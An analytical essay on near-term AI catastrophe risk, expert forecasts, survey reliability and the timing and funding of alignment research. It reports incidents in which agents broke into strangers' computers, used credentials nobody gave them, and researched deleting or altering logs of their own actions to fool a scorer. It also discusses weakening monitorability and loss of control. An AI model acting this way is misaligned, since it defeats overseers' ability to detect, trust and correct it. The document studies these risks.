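### Will people notice failures while they are small?

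Kapoor and Narayanan expect to learn from small failures, because clumsy agents will be caught long before capable ones could do serious damage. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt there will be any clear warning while AI is still weak enough to be safe. The events of 2026 give some support to both views.

People noticed the recent incidents and responded to them. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026), Rein writes for METR that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that the incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the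 tests, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had resumed most of the paused tests by the start of October.

In the OpenAI case, the run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Other failures took much longer to find. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old transcripts, which it began doing after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. For about seven months, nobody at the company had known that one of its models had got into a stranger's computers,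 and in that time Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and several more capable models.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found nothing else of similar severity. That is a strong result if Claude is good at spotting problems, but it might share blind spots with the Claude models it was checking.

Even mediocre detection can provide a warning if small failures are common. If people have an independent chance d of noticing each one, the chance that they notice at least one of n failures is

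1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

If companies had a 10% chance of noticing each small failure, they would have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20. This is a good argument for Kapoor and Narayanan's position, and it doesn't require companies to be especially vigilant. But if only three small failures came before a large one, the chance would drop to 27%. Better-behaved models could therefore give people less warning because they fail less often. The chances of noticing each failure also won't be independent if every agent built on the same model hides its actions in the same way.

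The value of d may not stay constant either. METR found that some agents in the July incident researched how to alter or delete the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. They wanted to fool a test rather than escape their supervisors, but both take the same skill. Rein argues that companies should protect the systems that record agents' behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

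Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism depends on companies investing enough to keep up with this. AISI's repairs and OpenAI's shelved model show that organisations can act on a warning, but it is less certain that they will get one in time. It would be useful for companies to publish how long they take to discover failures. If that delay falls from months to minutes as agents become more capable, small failures will probably remain useful warnings. If investigators instead keep finding old incidents by accident, or find that an agent has edited the logs, a year with few reported incidents will be much weaker evidence of safety.

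## What forecasters and experts expect, and how well they have done

People deciding now how seriously to take the risk can't wait for years of incident reports, so they turn to forecasts. Forecasts of AI capabilities have a track record, and most recent ones underestimated progress, but forecasts of catastrophe have almost no track record. How capable AI becomes doesn't determine how much harm it does, since AI could make brilliant discoveries without harming anyone, and a mediocre agent with access to a power grid could do a lot of harm. People easily confuse the two kinds of forecast because those who expect very capable AI soon often expect disaster too.

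### When experts expect AI to match professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel that includes AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people define in many ways. To count as AGI here, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

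- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

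The assumption matters. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and a 25% chance of coming by 2039 if it comes at all, gives it an overall chance by 2039 of

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%.

The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Although combining medians like this is only approximate, it shows that the panel considers AGI by the end of 2036 unlikely but far from impossible.

The milestone is also very demanding. A system that outperformed nearly every programmer, lawyer and biologist but was a mediocre therapist wouldn't qualify, although it might be extremely dangerous. And the panellists were forecasting when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

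The panel expects more change over the next 15 years or so than one might infer from "2050". Experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, in how much it changes society. They gave another 35% chance that it will rank higher, with agriculture or even the rise of humans.

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by then. The August 2026 survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The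 two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

Their different experience of AI at work may explain part of the gap. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may be seeing effects that everyone else will see later. They may also be generalising from programming, where AI is unusually good. In addition, people who already expected rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company.

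Someone could agree with both Anthropic's staff and the panel, since making one great discovery requires much less than outperforming top professionals in every office job.

### Almost everyone expected too little

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The figures for the first two tests in this table are Todd's own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most.

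| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
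| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date was wrong by about 28 years. Other experts were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That wasn't a bad forecast, but few of those experts can have expected this to happen within a year.

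Long deliberation didn't prevent such errors either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks, in which 169 experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts in four stages (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute 2025).

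Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so he often forecast results halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread slow early progress on tests. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If scores double every year, they take a year to go from 2% to 4%, which looks like hardly any progress, but only three more to reach 32%.

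Some people did expect too much. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, superintelligence arrives during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised this to about 75% in July. That is very accurate compared with the forecasts in the table.

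AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes the optimists look much worse. By August the site had been able to settle five predictions, and only one was correct. The failures include forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the loudest predictions about AI, which tend to be extreme, so these five are weak evidence of how well careful forecasters have done.

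### Do these misses show that 2050 is wrong?

The misses are a good reason to suspect that the panel's long-range dates are too late. How much too late depends on what the panellists thought would take so long. Suppose a forecaster expected AGI in 2050 because the kind of progress that benchmarks measure would take 24 years. If that progress turns out to be twice as fast, the date moves to 2038. But if the forecaster had allowed 12 of those years for benchmark progress and 12 for other obstacles, such as learning jobs where feedback is slow, and those obstacles take as long as expected, the date moves only to 2044.

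The underestimates were mostly of progress in mathematics and programming, and of AI companies' revenue. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation where that takes longest. Fast progress in mathematics may be weak evidence of when that will happen.

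Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, remark that predictions of advanced AI tend to fall around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Their own survey, from 2012 and 2013, gave a median of 2040 for machines that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2026 panel's date of 2050 was 24 years away. Its milestone is harder, so the two answers don't conflict, but people may say "about 25 years" partly because they think something will happen and have no idea when.

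Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the expert panel's average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose by only 0.2 points on a scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts answered before AI's mathematical results that autumn, and might give earlier dates now. In August, the AI Futures Project, which already expected rapid progress, shortened its timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026).

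A central estimate of 2050 is probably too late, perhaps by many years. The company leaders came closest over 18 months, but that doesn't show they are right about the long run. Eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that reach decades ahead, and a single trend that moved faster than expected could explain most of the errors at once.

### Estimates of catastrophe within ten years

Veiga reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, said it was above 10%. Within days, several other researchers spoke up. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

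These estimates don't fit well with the panel's dates. If AI had to meet the panel's definition of AGI before it could kill everyone, the median expert's 20% chance of AGI by 2039 would also be the upper limit on the chance of extinction from AI by then. A 10% risk would mean that AGI, if it came by 2039, had an even chance of killing everyone by the same date. Coxon and Hubinger must therefore expect very powerful AI much sooner than the panel does, or think that something short of AGI could kill everyone. Coxon seems mainly to expect it sooner, since he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

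The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is far more guarded. It describes the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control as "unusually ambiguous", which seems to mean that the evidence supports very different conclusions, not that the risk is small.

Someone could agree that the evidence is ambiguous and still arrive at 10%. Suppose a researcher finds two accounts of AI equally believable. In one, the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and in the other it is 19%. The average is 10%, although neither account gives that figure. Good evidence for one of them could quickly move the estimate close to 1% or 19%. An insurer's 10%, by contrast, might come from thousands of past claims, and one more claim would hardly change it.

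Experts also give high estimates for smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave their judgements over several rounds and saw how others had answered. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks, including AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. A catastrophic outcome meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

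The second threshold is much easier to reach than the first. Anyone who expects one enormously expensive cyberattack can give a high number without expecting many deaths. The estimates also become hard to believe together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks aren't independent, and one event could count under several headings, so the combined figure could be much lower. It is also doubtful that most of the experts would have said 85% if asked directly about the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030. People tend to give each item on a list a sizable probability without working out the total. At least this forecast can be roughly checked in a few years.

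### What surveys of AI researchers can show

Surveys of researchers about the risk from AI date back more than 50 years. Müller and Bostrom cite an early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known modern survey, with responses from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. For one question, 1,321 of them got a version about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

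Newspapers and campaigners can make this result sound mild by quoting the median or alarming by quoting the mean, which is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The question also had no time limit and included futures in which people survive but are disempowered, so the 5% should not be compared directly with Coxon's 10% for extinction within a decade. The 2023 answers are also dated, because they came before AI agents could do much useful work.

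Another version of the question set a time limit of 100 years. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that it also produced an answer of 5%. The risk with no time limit must be at least as large as the risk over a century, so the two answers are consistent. But they would also match if many people had simply picked a small round number that felt right. Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave a figure above 10%.

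Answers to questions about capability are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, notes that respondents gave very different dates for "high level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", though the two ideas sound similar. Expected dates for human-level performance also moved one to five decades earlier in the fourteen months between surveys. A great deal happened in AI in that time, but such a large shift shows that the forecasts were not very firm.

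The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that there was no "none of these" option, so people who expected even less progress than the slow scenario still had to choose one of the three. The institute revised its report after critics found a problem with how it had framed the question, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* shows.

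Survey results can depend more on who answers than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the 2023 question from people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard. Their median answer before the event started was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years may explain some of the difference, but people who spend an evening at an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

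Müller and Bostrom's results show the same effect among specialists. People who had attended conferences on general AI gave an average chance of 24% that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the average among the field's 100 most-cited authors was 8%. A combined average gives more weight to the more worried group, because 65% of the conference-goers replied but only 29% of the most-cited authors did.

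Coxon and Hubinger are an even more selective sample, since their estimates drew attention because they were alarming. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% has little reason to post about it and wouldn't make the news.

Newer surveys suggest that concern is common among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development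 of the most advanced AI. But someone could support that policy while putting the risk at only 2%.

The public is more pessimistic than the researchers, at least in polls. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Most of those who used chatbots also found them helpful. People may hold both views sincerely, but half the country is unlikely to be living normally while expecting AI to kill them. People answering such questions are probably expressing unease more than a considered probability.

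### Why nobody can check the extinction estimates

Weather forecasters can quickly check their calibration by seeing whether it rains on about 10% of the days for which they forecast a 10% chance. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, because it has never happened and could happen only once.

Even ten years without an extinction would be only weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance while the other gives it 1%. If everyone is still alive in 2037, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so your trust should move only from 50–50 to about 48–52.

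Skill at predicting other things is only partial evidence of skill at predicting harm from AI. Superforecasters have excellent records on elections and wars, which is a reason to listen to them, but they were among the worst at predicting recent AI progress. AI company leaders predicted that progress best, but predicting how fast models will improve is different from predicting how they will affect people. Someone could also be right about capability and wrong about harm because good safeguards arrived in time.

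It therefore makes little sense to argue about whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 10%. The estimates show that many well-informed people consider the risk too large to ignore. Anyone who wants to show that an estimate is wrong will have to examine the reasons behind it, which are easier to test.

### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those reasons in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026, whose guests included many leading AI researchers. They used language models to break each guest's argument about AI into its premises and sort them by type, such as claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgements. They then used the models to compare more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and to look for the disagreements from which the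 others followed.

About 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about current facts, and 11% were about values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about the current state of AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more.

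The pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. The optimists mostly saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

The guests on one podcast aren't a fair sample of experts. The language models also had to fill in unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. Value judgements were the type of premise that speakers most often left unsaid, so the study may have missed some conflicts over values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which is reassuring about the extraction but less so about the models' later analysis. Comparing arguments about extinction only with one another also leaves out people like Grossman, who disagree partly about priorities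 and would put present harms first.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more direct method and had concerned and sceptical forecasters work together on the question for months. This gave them every chance to clear up misunderstandings and make unstated values explicit. Koçak and colleagues report that the two sides barely moved towards each other. They still disagreed about what to expect from the future, how AI might lead to catastrophe, and what intelligence and control are, though neither side turned out to care less about humanity.

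That result makes sense because the two sides disagreed about whether AI systems will stay controllable once they are more capable than the people who supervise them. Nobody has seen that happen, so discussion couldn't settle it the way it can settle a misquoted fact or an ambiguous word. The discussions also took place before the incidents of July 2026, when agents did some of what the concerned side had predicted, on a small scale and in a way that people could still stop.

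## Why near-term risk is taken as a reason for alignment research

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% can both want more alignment research. The argument that leads them there has four premises:

1. AI may do serious harm soon.
2. Part of that harm would come from misalignment.
3. Research can reduce that part.
4. The research takes years, and nobody can buy those years later.

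If all four premises are true, researchers should start before anyone knows whether the harm is coming. The sides in the dispute doubt different premises. LeCun rejects the first. People who worry mostly about criminals, armies and governments think misalignment accounts for only a small part of the danger. MIRI accepts the first two but doubts that research can keep up with today's pace of AI development. Some evidence supports the third, because newer Claude models use credentials that nobody gave them far less often than Mythos 5 did. But what works on today's models may not work on much more capable ones.

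The fourth premise gets the least attention, but the argument depends on it at least as much as on the first.

### Starting now or in five years

Suppose that AI capable of serious harm has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, and that the research to make it safe takes six years. These numbers are invented. The chance that the AI arrives within n years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

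If researchers start today, the chance that they finish too late is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If they wait five years to start, they finish in year 11, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

The median arrival date in this example is over 13 years away, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is only about 40%. Someone could therefore think dangerous AI probably won't arrive within the decade and still have good reason to start alignment research now.

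The five-year wait matters only if the AI arrives after year 6 and before year 11. The probability of that depends on the yearly chance of arrival.

| Chance of arrival each year | Median arrival | Too late if research starts now | Too late if it starts in five years | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 26% | 43% | 17 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 47% | 69% | 22 points |
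| 25% | 2.4 years | 82% | 96% | 14 points |
| 50% | 1 year | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

Delaying alignment research does the most harm if dangerous AI is roughly five to 15 years away. If it is only a year away, a six-year project will almost certainly finish too late even if it starts now, and the useful options are quicker research or slower AI development. Very short timelines therefore weaken the case for long research projects, even though the people who expect them are often the most eager for alignment research.

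The example treats research as all or nothing, though half-finished work would probably help too. It also assumes that the work takes six years whenever it starts, which is the fourth premise. Suppose instead that researchers who waited five years could study much better AI systems and finish in two years. They would finish in year seven, with a 30% chance of being late, only slightly higher than the 26% if they started now. Waiting would add no risk of being late only if it shortened the work to one year.

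### When work on a distant risk is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord considered whether work on a risk is worth more early or late. His main reason for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell which work will help. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

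Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. A field heading in the wrong direction should change course sooner, and people who train early have longer to use their training. An hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord also mentions *serial depth*, meaning that some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth. This consideration is the closest to the fourth premise, and Ord was least certain of it. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

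In his essay, Ord therefore argued mostly for building up people, money and influence first and leaving most specific research until later. He made an exception for early research that attracts academics to the problem or shows whether a risk is credible. One reader replied that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like talking about it.

In 2014 Ord relied on a survey that put human-level AI in about 2040. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out that nobody knew the date, and that this uncertainty affects when to work on AI safety. Only the people already working on safety could help if AI came early, while many others would have time to contribute if it came late.

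Cotton-Barratt compared the value of a little extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that ("later"). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasons, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 1,000 years of work in total as on one that will get 10,000. The ratio of the two values is

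value of "soon" work / value of "later" work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (ratio of total effort, later to soon),

where relevance measures how well people today can tell what will help. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was much less likely to come soon, yet work on that possibility came out about three times as valuable.

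A second model included only the effect of today's work attracting future work, and it came out in favour of the "later" problem by about half. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival. The estimates hardly support a firmer one, since multiplying everyone's lowest answers in the first model gives about 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

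His "soon" period runs until 2035, so it covers nearly all of the next decade. The people who acted on his argument in 2015 were preparing for something that many of their colleagues thought unlikely. He noticed that few would want to do this because, if AI didn't come soon, twenty years of work would probably look like a waste afterwards, even if it had been a sensible bet.

Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research group Forethought in March 2026. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range is from three to 100 years away. Ord compares officials who use this uncertainty as an excuse to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't work either, because it probably won't clear until the transformation is under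 way.

He puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He also now thinks that direct work on AI safety has extra value because few people are doing it. This is a shift in emphasis from 2014, but it is consistent with his earlier reasoning because the danger is now closer and easier to see. He still worries that specialists already focus too much on very early dates and neglect slower projects, such as training students or founding new fields.

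### How much a society should spend

These arguments don't establish how much research is enough. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) addressed that question using the methods governments use for road safety. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head. If the danger comes within the next 10 to 20 years, spreading that amount over the period gives 5% to 10% of income each year, before accounting for how effective the spending is.

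In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of their consumption. Jones's deliberately low guesses are 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which give 0.018, or a little under 2% of GDP.

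The main version of the model assumes a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years away. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It also assumes that people value their own lives but not future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5%.

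Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones, including risks anywhere between zero and 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For example, the best share is zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other main assumptions are unchanged.

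As in the timing example, the case for acting doesn't disappear when the risk moves back a decade. If the danger is five years away, the best share of GDP to spend is 16.9% a year, and if it is 20 years away, the share is 10.2%. The more distant danger justifies less spending each year but more in total, about two years' worth of GDP compared with 0.85.

The model is much less informative about whether the spending would work, because its assumption about how much risk a year's GDP could remove is a guess that no data exist to check. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, praised the paper as bold and transparent but stressed the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Someone who thinks alignment research achieves nothing could accept all of the model's equations and still conclude that nothing should be spent on it.

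Jones's total also covers spending on anything else that reduces the risk, including defences against engineered viruses. It is best read as a reply to people who think that only extreme beliefs could justify spending large sums. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford, quotes him as saying "You don’t have to believe the probability is 90%" to want to act. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to people who might live in the distant future.

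### How large the field is

Jones told Gilson that spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, would be justified, and that this is far more than anyone spends now. Roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and about 500 more worked on policy and other non-technical work. Split among these 1,100 people, $310 billion would be about $280 million each per year. The field couldn't use that much money soon, which supports Ord's earlier advice to train people first.

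AI safety research is growing quickly. Its share of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% so far in 2026. Most of the recent growth came from researchers with no link to the specialist safety organisations.

Funding is also arriving faster. Resolution, the non-profit where Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist, will receive $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The head of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Other funds are much smaller. A British government notice for *The Alignment Project* describes a £15 million international fund for alignment research,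 to which OpenAI committed $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

The $160 million is less than 2% of the $10 billion that the Claude 5.5 models reportedly cost to develop. This comparison excludes what AI companies spend on their own alignment work, which may well exceed all the outside grants. But outside researchers are free to publish a finding that would delay a product, while company employees are not.

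They aren't entirely independent of the industry, however. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only some of that would go to AI safety. Stan points out that scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value them. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is one beneficiary of the existing money and runs on a $36 million grant.

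Anthropic had gone public by late November. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), people who know the field discuss the chance that the leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one cites an estimate of 10%. Another suggests that a crash might not matter much, because it would probably mean that dangerous AI was further away. Even then, a distant danger can still justify early work, and a field that dismissed its students in a crash would take years to rebuild.

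### Could early research study the wrong systems?

An old objection to alignment research is that it comes too early to be useful, and recent history gives this some support. Amodei says that slowing AI down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

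This argument is about when to slow down. It suggests that much more research is worth doing now than in 2023, because people can watch real agents break rules and test whether a change in training stops them. It doesn't show that early research was worthless, and Amodei himself had been working on AI risks since 2016.

But the same objection could apply to today's agents in a few years. If models from 2023 revealed little about today's agents, experiments on these agents may also reveal little about superintelligence, and might miss the problems that Irving expects once AI systems surpass their supervisors.

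Researchers can reduce the risk that their work becomes obsolete by choosing questions that don't depend on one kind of model. One such question is how a person can judge an argument between two experts who both know more than the judge does. That problem existed before language models and will probably outlast them. Work on a quirk of one company's latest model becomes obsolete sooner, though it may protect that company's customers in the meantime.

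### Could AI do the research later?

The case for paying people to do alignment research now is weaker if AI systems will soon do it much faster. In the timing example, suppose that from year five AI can do the work six times as fast. Researchers who waited five years would finish in year six and be late 26% of the time. If they started now and used the same help when it came, they would finish a little after year five and be late 23% of the time. Waiting would then raise the chance of being late by only three percentage points, instead of 17.

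The weak point is that AI good enough to do this would probably speed up capability research as well. Suppose that the yearly chance of dangerous AI jumps from 5% to 40% in year five, when the research help arrives. Researchers who waited would be late 54% of the time and those who started now 29% of the time. Waiting would therefore raise their chance of being late by 25 points, a larger increase than without any help from AI. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether AI speeds up safety work more than it speeds up everything else.

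Resolution draws the opposite conclusion from the objection and argues that the time to automate alignment research is now. It argues that the best models have only recently become able to make real progress in theory, and that theory is a good place to use them because its answers can be checked in more ways. The autumn's computer-checked proofs make this plausible for the mathematical parts of alignment. However, a correct proof can still be about a simplified model of AI that leaves out whatever goes wrong in practice.

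Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI for safety research "nebulous". This year's experiments suggest that agents still need people to choose the problem and write the scoring rules. Researchers have not agreed on scoring rules for what matters most in alignment, such as whether a system is hiding its aims. People would have to develop those rules before they could safely hand the rest of the work to AI, and they would need a way to check results from a system that might be misaligned.

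### Could alignment work make AI more dangerous?

Research meant to make AI safe can also make it more useful. A firm that trusts its agent will give it more work and wider access, in line with the argument from delegation. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment problems can delay a release, so solving them removes one cause of delay.

Amodei admits a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show that careful practice can succeed commercially so that rivals copy it. Amodei says this works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then join both the race towards safety and the race towards superintelligence. He thinks the safety standard that wins is still far too low to make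 this worthwhile.

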